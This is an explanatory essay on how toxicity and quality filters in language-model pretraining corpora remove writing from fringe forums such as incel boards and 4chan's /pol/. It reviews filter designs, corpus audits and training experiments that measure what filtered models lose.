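# What language models lose about online subcultures when toxic forum text is filtered out

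## Toxicity filters, fringe forums and what a model could lose

Toxicity filtering removes rude, insulting, threatening or hateful text from a corpus, the very large body of text from which a language model learns to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers filter the corpus mainly so that the finished model will produce less abuse, but the filters can also remove much of the writing of certain online subcultures, among them incel forums, the white supremacist board Stormfront and /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan. These communities write in slang that outsiders often misread, and people who moderate websites or study extremism have practical reasons to want a model that interprets it correctly. No known study has trained one model with such text and another without it and then compared their knowledge of the communities,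 so the evidence for what a model loses is indirect.

### From a corpus to a model

A developer trains a chatbot in two stages. In the first and much longer stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the corpus, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual text slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which will continue any text a user supplies, whether polite or not. In the second stage, post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant by training it on sample answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on rewards for answers that pass some check. The developer also discourages unwanted output, such as insults, at this stage.

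Most companies publish little about either stage, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) traces one family of models from raw web pages to finished assistant. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, none later than 31 December 2024. They removed spam and adult sites by address, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English. They deleted duplicates, sorted the remainder by topic and gave each document a quality score. Pretraining used about 5.9 trillion tokens from this pool and other sources, such as academic papers and computer code. Two much shorter rounds of training then completed the base model. For the larger model, all of this took about 47 days of computing, and post-training took roughly 9.

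Filtering comes before any of that computing. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), gives the usual order as quality filtering, then the deletion of duplicates, then toxicity filtering. The removed text contributes nothing to the base model. Post-training is poorly suited to filling the gap because its data sets are comparatively small and, for Olmo 3, concentrate on mathematics, coding, following instructions and general conversation.

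### How a filter decides

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts toxicity filters into those that work on web addresses, on word lists and on classifiers. Address filters are the bluntest. Many developers use the UT1 blocklist, which *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes as a set of themed lists that schools commonly use to control internet access. The pipeline described in *FLUX* (2026) removes every site listed under any UT1 category before analyzing its content. A forum on such a list would disappear entirely, including harmless threads about cooking. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a corpus whose makers banned 4.6 million domains and scored the remaining addresses for suspicious words. They based their adult filter on addresses rather than page content because content filters tended to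 catch legal and medical text and writing by minorities.

Word-list filters check the text of a page. C4, a widely used web corpus, excludes every document that contained even one entry from a public list of obscene words. This rule applies no matter how a word is used. Arnett and colleagues found "bitch" many times in a collection of historical newspapers, always meaning a female dog or other animal. Developers can make the filter less strict by counting the profane words. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for mobile phones, applies the same list but discards a text only when its share of profane words exceeds a set limit.

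Classifiers replace the word list with a small model trained on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that a word list returns a yes or a no, whereas a classifier returns a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which text counts as toxic. Lowering the threshold removes more abuse, but also more harmless text that resembles it. For its Portuguese corpus, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) set the threshold at 3 on its own toxicity scale and moved documents above it into a separate collection for researchers instead of deleting them.

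The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw opened to the public in 2017. It scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition fits a newspaper's comment page better than a forum whose regulars insult one another daily and stay for years.

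Perspective's scores are also easy to misread. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a balance no real corpus has. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it. Researchers nevertheless chose cut-offs such as 0.7 ad hoc, often without reporting them. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or in reply to what.

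Hartmann and colleagues also found that, of 223 papers, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models. When a developer does both, the filter's errors are hard to detect, because the model is trained without the text that Perspective wrongly scored as toxic and is then evaluated by the same standard. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, after which nobody will be able to rerun the original scoring.

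Quality filters have a different purpose from toxicity filters but may remove some of the same text. They keep pages that resemble a trusted reference and drop or thin out the rest. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites CCNet, a corpus made by filtering Common Crawl with simple language models trained on Wikipedia. It notes that filters built on Wikipedia and similar sources tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Ettinger and colleagues used question-and-answer and chatbot data as their examples of good text, then sampled by quality within each topic. One of their illustrative curves discards the lowest-quality 40 per cent of the data and repeats the top 5 per cent seven times. Forum slang could score poorly under such a scheme even if it contained no insults.

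### One thread, removed whole

Suppose a thread on an incel forum has 20 posts. A newcomer asks what two of the forum's words mean, several members explain, others argue over the definitions, and one tells him that the whole outlook is nonsense and he should log off. Two of the posts contain slurs and wish harm on women. A web crawler saves the page as one document. The developer's classifier scores the document at 0.74, above the removal threshold of 0.70, so the filter removes all 20 posts, including the definitions, the argument over them and the dissent.

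At a threshold of 0.80, the filter would have kept all 20 posts, including the two abusive ones. If the developer had scored each post separately, the other 18 might have survived, though some would now be replies to deleted posts. C4's one-word rule would have removed the whole thread for a single slur, and an address blocklist would have removed it without checking the text. If the developer had sent the page to Perspective in one piece, the score would have been based on only the first 501 characters, so whether the thread was kept would have depended on whether the abusive posts came early. Deleting those two posts by hand might not have saved the other 18, because a quality filter could still reject them for reading so little like an encyclopedia.

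### Fringe forums and why they coin words

A fringe forum is an online community outside the mainstream whose norms permit abusive or extremist talk. Some began on large platforms and left under pressure. Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are mostly young men who blame women and society for their lack of sexual relationships. Reddit banned their main board, r/Incels, on 7 November 2017 for inciting violence against women, and within hours sympathisers had founded an independent site, Incels.is. *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) reports 2.4 million posts in a June 2019 copy of that site and 6.4 million posts from 18 incel boards on Reddit. A filter that blocks only the independent site's address therefore does not remove the community's language from a corpus.

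That language is a cryptolect, a vocabulary whose meaning outsiders miss. *The incel lexicon* (Gothard, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how members build words on the ending "-cel". A "volcel" is celibate by choice; a "fakecel" claims to be an incel but has relationships with women; a "truecel" is a genuine incel; a "dotacel" presumably plays the video game Dota. Members coin such words to sort themselves into types and to tie their own traits to the movement. They also use them to joke, which makes the misogyny easier to pass off as harmless.

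Gothard and colleagues identified incel vocabulary by ranking every word by frequency in about 3.5 million incel comments and in 2 million random Reddit comments, then looking for the largest differences. "Foids", a dehumanising word for women, ranked 329th in the incel comments and 40,759th in the Reddit sample, so a model could hardly learn it from ordinary conversation. "Cope" ranked 192nd and roughly 7,077th. It is a common word, but on incel boards it often means a comforting self-deception. If a model's training text contained only the ordinary sense, nothing would indicate that another was missing.

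A dogwhistle is an expression that deliberately carries an innocent meaning for the public and another, often hateful, meaning for insiders. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) uses "cosmopolitan" as its standard example. Most people take the word to mean worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. A speaker who is challenged can always claim to have meant the innocent sense. Dogwhistles also help users evade automated moderation, and they keep changing because they stop working once everybody understands them.

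A word-list filter would miss a sentence that uses "cosmopolitan" in the coded sense, but would probably remove one that reveals the code by setting the word beside an open slur. A filtered corpus could therefore, in principle, keep the dogwhistle but lose the text that shows what it means. News reports, academic articles and glossaries also explain such terms, but how far they make up for the loss needs to be tested. The later section on tests of finished models discusses *IYKYK* (2025), which examines whether language models can decode extremist vocabulary.

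### Four possible losses

"Understanding a subculture" covers several abilities, and a model may have some without the others. The most basic is toxicity identification, which means telling toxic text from harmless text. In the invented thread, a model with this ability would flag the two vicious posts and leave the other 18 alone. It might do so by recognizing the slurs and threats, even if it couldn't explain what a truecel is.

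A good glossary could supply much of the meaning of coded words, but it would help far less with following how people radicalise, or come to hold extreme views over time. The evidence for that lies in the order of many posts, written over months and often across several sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had to compare the active users of dozens of communities to study movement between them. A filter that removed the angriest threads and kept the milder ones would leave the early part of such a history and remove the later part.

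A model could also lose the ability to portray members of these forums. A novelist may want a convincing incel character, and a researcher may want to simulate a hostile forum to test a moderation policy. Both would need the model to capture the rhythm of members' speech, their jokes and their internal disputes. A model that can define all of a forum's slang might still write a character its members wouldn't recognise.

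### Three reasons a model might fail

If a chatbot cannot say what "foid" means, its training data may have contained the word too rarely or not at all. Filtering is one possible cause, but a crawler may also have missed the text before any filter ran, because Common Crawl holds only partial samples of the web and 4chan deletes its threads after a short time.

The model may also have learned the meaning in pretraining and then learned in post-training not to give it. A refusal or a deliberately vague answer can look much like ignorance. Many developers also add a guardrail, a separate program that checks requests and answers while people use the chatbot, and this may block a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given.

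A word may also be rare in a model's training data because it became common only after the data was collected. On the boards that Gothard and colleagues studied, the use of "foid" and "foids" began to climb in May 2018. A corpus that ended that April would have contained few uses of either word, however lenient the developer's filters were.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Restoring forum text to the corpus would not help if the model has learned the material but withholds it, and an old archive would not contain this year's slang. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher can put the same question to a base model and to the assistant made from it, compare answers about words coined before and after the corpus ends, and, if the developer has published the corpus, search it for the word. Later sections test the three explanations with this kind of evidence, though the developers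 of most commercial chatbots have released neither the base model nor the corpus.

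## What filters take out of training corpora

To measure what a filter removes, a researcher needs the same corpus with and without it. Few developers publish both versions, but in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) released copies of C4 with and without its rule against obscene words.

The word list cut the corpus from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, a loss of about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text. Removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed. Long pages are more likely to be removed, and a forum thread saved as one document may run to several thousand words.

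### Whose text the word list removed

Much of the removed text was not pornographic. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The team also read a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 per cent of those with "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

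The team then estimated each document's dialect with a model based on 60 million tweets and on census data for the places they came from. The word list excluded 42 per cent of the documents classed as African American English, 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 per cent of those classed as white-aligned English. These labels are statistical guesses based on wording and don't establish who wrote each document. The gap still suggests that a community loses far more of its writing when its everyday vocabulary overlaps with the list. Incel boards and /pol/ use slurs and obscenities routinely, so their losses are probably heavier still, but the dialect model has no category for fringe forums, so the audit's data can't be used to check this.

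The word list also misses some hostile text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that a search for offensive terms and mentions of minorities flagged 0.01 per cent of documents in the finished C4, while a classifier flagged 5.75 per cent. The low first figure is unsurprising after a word-list filter. The classifier figure is on the high side because one toxic sentence was enough to flag a whole document, but it is consistent with the warning from Dodge and colleagues that people can express hatred without using any listed word.

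### Seven filters on the same web pages

C4's list is one of many filter designs. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They drew five samples from the August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They then used software to find mentions of people who have an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample had about 128,000 such mentions. They grouped the people by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. They then ran each filter and counted the mentions it removed.

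Two of the filters were word lists: the one used for C4, and one drawn from Hatebase, a collection of hate-speech terms. Three were toxicity classifiers: Perspective, an open-source tool called profanity-check, and the classifier that the Allen Institute for AI used on its Dolma corpus. The last two were quality filters. One was trained to distinguish Wikipedia articles from random web pages, and the other was trained the same way on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The table gives the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

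| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter, OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

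The word lists and toxicity classifiers affected women most. Among Western women, the occupation they flagged most often was "pornographic actor", although it was not one of the group's most common occupations in the samples. Switching classifiers changes both how much text is removed and which text. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check's results matched only 35.8 per cent of those from Dolma's classifier.

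The quality filters removed far more than any of the others. Based on volume alone, filters seem more likely to remove a forum post because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia than because it is abusive.

That inference needs care because Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences but the quality filters to whole documents. C4 itself deletes the entire page that contains a listed word, so it removes more text than the word list did in this experiment. They also counted only people notable enough for Wikidata, so their figures would not include a thread in which anonymous users insult one another, or women in general.

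In one of their results, however, toxic sentences were more likely than ordinary ones to survive a quality filter. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85 per cent of all sentences but 90.5 per cent of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged (the article's running text gives 93.5). The OpenWebText-based filter kept 55 per cent of all sentences and 69.3 per cent of the flagged ones.

The kind of page involved may explain this. Toxic sentences about well-known people often come from news and entertainment stories, and *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat different sorts of website, reports that classifiers trained on pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia score news and media sites highly. If that happened here, the filters were keeping edited prose on unpleasant subjects. They could treat slang-filled threads quite differently, but the experiment did not test those separately.

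### How forum writing fares under quality rules

Forum threads that explain a subculture's terms may score badly on filters for educational value. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), researchers rewrote web documents in Wikipedia's style and scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, a widely used model that rates pages for educational value. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. An encyclopedic definition of "truecel" would therefore tend to outscore the same definition in a member's own words. Style is not the main obstacle, though, because the FineWeb-Edu corpus, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), uses a cut-off of 3, which a typical page misses in either version. The filter also shifts the mix of subjects toward education and history and away from entertainment and business.

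Cruder rules may matter as much as classifiers. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes the Allen Institute's open corpus of three trillion tokens. One of its filtering rules deletes paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, which forum users often leave out. That rule alone marked 22.7 per cent of the characters in the web pages for removal.

Filters can also remove a page because of its vocabulary. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), on an open multilingual model, reports that the model's developers dropped pages from one of their web sources if the CCNet perplexity was above 1,000. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. CCNet's models were trained on Wikipedia, so a page full of coinages such as "fakecel" would probably have high perplexity.

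Filters don't always favour formal writing, however. *AboutMe* found that nearly all the quality filters it tested removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even when the two covered the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editors. The study used websites on which people or organisations describe themselves, so its findings may not apply to forum threads of one-line replies.

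A thread must also pass every filter. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that their quality, toxicity and duplicate filters overlapped very little in the text they removed. A post that is both abusive and badly punctuated therefore has two largely separate chances of being removed, and the quality filter can still remove a harmless reply in the same thread.

### What developers disclose

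Most developers say too little about their filters for anyone to estimate these losses. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the methods for removing harmful text into eight types. They found no mention of any method for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. They report that the earliest models had no such filtering, and that criticism of web corpora around 2021 led some developers to build and publish filters. Later reports describe pretraining filters only in general terms and give more attention to post-training.

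Published accounts of how Meta filtered the training data for Llama 3 don't show how much fringe-forum writing remained. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta's team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later step. Arnett and colleagues list Llama 3 among the models whose developers removed pages by URL. These accounts can both be true, since a team may block some sites and keep hostile text from the rest. Google's practice differed between models. Arnett and colleagues report that it filtered the data for Gopher with SafeSearch, which mainly targets pornography, but used Perspective to label part of the data for PaLM 2.

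Sexual content is often the main target. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a blocklist of 4.6 million entries, nearly 99 per cent of them adult sites. The rest cover phishing, dating, gambling, file hosting and sites connected with network attacks. No category covers hate or extremism, so the list would not have blocked Stormfront merely for being a white supremacist board. In a trial on 832 million pages, the list matched 0.73 per cent. Some matches were mistakes, including popular-culture news sites and blogging platforms that the team then removed from the list.

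Disclosure can be uneven within a single document. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the learning rate of its 501-billion-parameter open-weight model to nine significant figures. On harmful text in the pretraining data, it reports removing sexual material and personal data and promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future. It does not give a toxicity threshold or the amount of text removed for safety reasons.

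The same report gives token counts for quality filtering. After deleting near-duplicates, Reflection AI had 47.0 trillion tokens of general English web text. Simple rules cut this to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier then cut it to 6.7 trillion, a total loss of 86 per cent. How much of the lost text came from forums is unknown.

To check whether its classifier confused a page's subject with its quality, Reflection AI measured how well several classifiers separated good documents from bad in a small set of difficult ones, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, its own classifier scored 0.913 and FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.517. Reflection AI's classifier might keep a careful essay about incels, but there is no reason to think it would keep the incels' own threads.

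### Forum text in open corpora

A few developers have explicitly decided how to handle forums. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) lists 5ch.net, a large anonymous Japanese forum, among the sites its authors blocked entirely. They write that they preferred to block too much rather than too little, and accepted the loss of many harmless websites.

Dolma's filtering of Reddit is the most fully documented case. Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 subreddits (Reddit's boards) because Reddit had banned them or because more than 10 per cent of their posts were tagged "not safe for work". The list merges several records of banned boards, so it presumably covers r/Incels. From the remaining boards, they dropped comments under 500 characters, opening posts under 400 characters, comments with a net score below three votes, and anything a moderator had removed.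 The comment minimum is some 80 or 90 words, which excludes most jokes, insults and quick explanations of slang on any board. The team notes that low scores are more common for comments that provoke heated argument.

After filtering, Reddit still supplied 377 million documents and 89 billion tokens, about 3 per cent of the Dolma corpus. Dolma's developers tried joining each thread into one document, but chose to keep every comment separate because small test models trained that way did better on general benchmarks. Dolma may therefore separate a forum member's explanation of a word from the question that prompted it.

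For web pages, Soldaini and colleagues tried two thresholds for the toxicity classifiers they used to delete individual sentences. The lenient threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3 per cent of the text and the strict one 29.1 to 34.9 per cent. The strict threshold gave better benchmark results, but they used the lenient one because they needed the volume of text, and planned stricter thresholds for later versions. None of the benchmarks tested knowledge of online subcultures, so the comparison would not have shown any loss of that knowledge.

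No published audit appears to give the amount of text from 4chan, Incels.is or Stormfront in C4, Dolma or FineWeb both before and after filtering. The comparison should be feasible for C4, because Dodge and colleagues released the unfiltered and filtered versions and each document comes from a single web address.

The tools for sorting web text are too coarse to show which online subcultures filters remove. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that assign each page to one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, and they found that quality filters change the proportions of both. But their test models could not reliably separate discussion forums from comment sections, so they merged the two. An incel forum would therefore get the same format label as the comments under a recipe. Small sites are also hard to track individually. In a sample of 200 billion tokens,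 14.7 million website names had no more than about a thousand documents each.

*Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) provides an indirect way to check what a training corpus lacks. The researchers trained six otherwise similar models on different corpora, including C4 and Dolma, and assembled test text from 16 sources. These include /pol/, the lightly moderated social network Gab, and a set of incel and other "manosphere" boards. If one model predicts /pol/ posts much worse than another, its corpus probably contains less text of that kind. However, the researchers leave the fringe sources out of their headline comparison, and they warn against treating good prediction of a community's text as evidence that a model has the skills that community's members value.

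### What outsiders' descriptions can replace

Even an exact count of deleted posts would not show that a model had lost an ability. Dodge and colleagues write that models will perform poorly on text from and about minorities as a direct consequence of the word list, but they audited only the corpus and did not test this by training models on the filtered and unfiltered copies. It is even less certain that removing text from fringe forums leaves a model without knowledge of those communities, because journalists, researchers and campaigners constantly write about them.

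Some of this writing is detailed. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, traces the chan sites back to Japan, where the image board Futaba opened in 2001. Two years later, 15-year-old Christopher Poole created 4chan by roughly translating Futaba's software into English. In The Conversation, researchers who analysed 8 million posts from /pol/ explain to general readers how the board works and how its users organise abuse on other websites. SPLC's *McInnes, Molyneux, and 4chan* (2018), from an American civil rights group that monitors extremists, uses two threads in which members of a white nationalist forum recount how they were drawn in. Many name the commentator Gavin McInnes as their introduction to the movement. A model trained on that article could learn a typical route into white nationalism even if the forum itself were filtered out.

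Large corpora contain a lot of encyclopedic, news and academic text. Wikipedia and newspapers are among the best-represented websites in C4. Dolma includes 4.3 billion tokens of encyclopedic text and 70 billion tokens of academic papers. The papers come from a collection called peS2o, which Dolma's makers added without further filtering. peS2o had the highest rate of matches in the word search that *What's In My Big Data?* ran on several corpora. The search terms include neutral names for minorities, so many matches may come from medical or social research. Still, a paper such as Gothard and colleagues' study of incel vocabulary could enter a corpus this way with its slurs intact.

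Web versions of outsiders' writing about these subcultures are less likely to survive filtering. C4's rule would delete a news report that quoted one listed slur, just as it deleted pages on law and medicine. Quality filters would be more likely to keep the report than the thread it quotes. If the two kinds of filter work together as these audits suggest, outsiders supply a growing share of the corpus's information about incels or /pol/.

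Outsiders' accounts also have gaps. Journalists quote posts that make a point, but the forum's thousands of routine posts show how often members use a word, which members object to it and when it is a joke. Outsiders pick up new slang late and miss some of it entirely. If a model's training data contains "foid" only in articles about incels, the model might define the word correctly but still predict poorly how two incels would argue over it.

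## Models trained on filtered and unfiltered text

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to see how filtering changes a model's abilities. They used versions of C4 and the Pile that differed in age, source, quality and toxicity. The Pile is a public collection of 22 sources, including web pages, books, biomedical papers and computer code.

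### Eight versions of C4

The team started with a copy of C4 that still contained the pages with obscene words, and used Perspective to score every document for toxicity. They then pretrained a separate model on each of eight versions of this corpus. One version was unfiltered, and five dropped documents that scored above thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Another applied C4's usual word list. The last dropped the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06, which made up 8 per cent of the data.

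To measure toxic output, they had each model continue a set of prompts many times and recorded how often Perspective scored a continuation at 0.5 or higher. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model, training it briefly on labelled examples of the task, and then tested it on fresh examples. They used three data sets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive remarks, including stereotypes that a remark only implies. DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to fool a classifier, and the team tested on two rounds of it. ToxiGen concentrates on subtle hostility towards minority groups. The score on each test is the chance, in per cent, that the model ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 50. Since every model had the same fine-tuning, consistent differences between them should come from pretraining.

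The table compares each model with the one trained on unfiltered C4. The figures for identification and toxic output are average percentage changes across the tests. The last column gives the change in the average score on many question-answering data sets, most of them unrelated to toxicity.

| Documents removed | Data kept (%) | Toxicity identification | Toxic output | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
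| Below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92 | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95 | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86 | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76 | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61 | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

Heavier filtering made the models less abusive but worse at recognising abuse. The inverse filter made its model more abusive but better at recognising abuse, with the best identification score of the eight models on every test. The word list lowered identification by 1.8 per cent, as much as the 0.5 threshold did, but cut toxic output by only 26 per cent. The pattern was the same but milder on the Pile, where the 0.3 threshold kept 60 per cent of the data and lowered identification by 2.7 per cent and toxic output by 31 per cent.

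Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should use pretraining to make the model good at identifying toxicity, since they can curb toxic output afterward. The researchers recommended an inverse filter for developers who care most about identifying toxicity.

### How far to trust the drop

Most of the losses are small, and the one large loss comes mainly from a single data set, DynaHate. At the 0.3 threshold on C4, the score on the later DynaHate round fell from 84.2 to 75.6 and on the earlier round from 89.0 to 82.1. Scores on Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen each fell by less than two points. The small drop on ToxiGen, from 91.1 to 90.2, suggests that filtering does not mainly damage a model's ability to recognize veiled hostility. On the Pile, scores on each DynaHate round fell by about three points at the same threshold.

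The team could afford to train each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which on Social Bias Frames are 91.2 and 93.1. The inverse filter scored 93.2, clearly better than the first figure but about the same as the second. The averages depend less on which set is used. Compared with the second set, the inverse filter still gains about 1.5 per cent on average and the 0.3 threshold still loses about 5.1 per cent. A gap between two neighbouring thresholds is weak evidence, but a decline that continues across five thresholds in two corpora is unlikely to be due to chance.

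Filtering also shrinks the corpus, and Longpre and colleagues concede that this may explain the losses in question answering. It is a weaker explanation for the losses in identification. They trained every model for the same 88,064 steps, so a model with a smaller corpus processed just as much text, with more repetition. Identification rose by 1.8 per cent when they applied a quality filter that discarded 54 per cent of C4. This gain was slightly bigger than the inverse filter's, although the quality filter left half as much text.

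A more serious concern is that much of the text the toxicity filter removed, based on Perspective scores, may have been competent prose with swearing or sex in it. In both C4 and the Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than the least toxic ones, and in C4 they were 2.5 times as long as the average document. Among the Pile's sources, books contained the most profanity and sexual material. The experiment therefore can't show whether the filtered models identify toxicity less well because their training data contained less abuse or because it contained fewer novels.

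### Removing whole sources

The Pile's compilers kept its sources separate, which made a different test possible. Longpre and colleagues sorted the sources into nine groups and trained a model without each group in turn. The table shows the results for seven of the nine groups, as changes relative to the model trained on the full Pile.

| Source removed | Share of data (%) | Toxicity identification | Toxic output | Question answering |
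|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.8 |
| OpenWeb | 6.9 | −1.5 | −5.2 | −1.4 |
| Books | 6.9 | −1.3 | −6.2 | −2.7 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1 | −0.4 | +4.2 | −0.3 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Social | 1.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

These figures are further evidence that identification does not depend on the volume of text alone. Code and mathematics made up nearly three times as much of the Pile as OpenWeb, a version of OpenWebText, but only removing OpenWeb did any harm.

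The "social" text group consisted of Ubuntu technical-support chat logs, European Parliament proceedings, emails from the energy company Enron, posts from the technology site Hacker News, and film and video subtitles. It contained no fringe forum, and the Pile's compilers had also left out some candidate sources because they were too toxic or explicit. The +0.1 result therefore shows that a model can identify toxicity without parliamentary debates and subtitles, but it has no bearing on /pol/ or Incels.is.

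Any fringe-forum pages in the Pile were probably in Common Crawl, which also contained news reports and blog posts about the same forums. Removing Common Crawl removed both, along with a lot of other text, so nobody can tell how much of the 1.9 per cent loss came from losing either one.

The question-answering results for each subject tell us more about what happens to specialised knowledge. The score on academic questions rose by 2.2 when the team removed academic papers and fell by 5.9 when they removed Common Crawl. The team suggests that a dedicated source adds little because the open web and books already cover most academic topics. Removing the biomedical papers, however, lowered the score on biomedical questions by 5.8, more than removing any other group did.

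Knowledge of fringe forums could resemble either case. Outsiders' writing may supply the definitions, much as the open web supplies school science, but losing the forums' record of everyday usage might do the same sort of damage as removing the biomedical papers. A toxicity identification test would be a poor way to detect that damage. The model trained without biomedical papers lost only 0.2 per cent on identification because the test didn't cover medicine, and these tests likewise measure whether a model can identify toxic text, not whether it knows what the words mean.

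Fine-tuning may also hide losses from filtering. Before its test, each model trained for 10,000 steps on text labelled toxic or harmless, with 128 examples per step. A model that had never seen a slur in pretraining could learn from these examples to associate the word with toxicity. A user who asks a chatbot what "foid" means gives it no such examples. Longpre and colleagues suspect that their findings carry over to models that simply answer prompts, but they did not test this, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could well be wider there.

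### How well filtered models predict hostile text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 and on three filtered versions of it, then compared them without fine-tuning. They used very strict thresholds, dropping documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85, 57 and 22 per cent of the documents. Their "unfiltered" C4 had already been through the obscene-word rule, so the experiment mostly tests the removal of hostile pages that contain no listed word.

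A model's loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. On pages with toxicity scores below 0.1, the strictest filter raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47, or 7 per cent. On pages scoring 0.5 or more, it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.52, or 34 per cent. A rise of 0.9 means the filtered model typically gives the right token about two-fifths of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it.

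The mildest filter, which dropped 15 per cent of the documents, caused much of this damage. It raised the loss on toxic pages to 3.16 but barely affected harmless pages, where the loss rose to 2.33. Welbl and colleagues also trained a 417-million-parameter model on unfiltered C4, and it predicted text across C4 as a whole about as well as the most heavily filtered large model. On toxic pages the small model's loss was 2.91, compared with 3.52 for the filtered model, so filtering hadn't simply made the large model weaker all round.

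This result is the clearest evidence that a toxicity filter leaves a specific gap in what a model learns, but predicting hostile text is not the same as understanding it. The study has weaker evidence that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity. The researchers trained a small toxicity classifier on the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They measured the classifier by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flagged items that are toxic with the share of toxic items that are flagged. The strictest filter lowered F1 from 78 to 73, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent. Some of the drop in F1 may therefore reflect a model that is worse in general.

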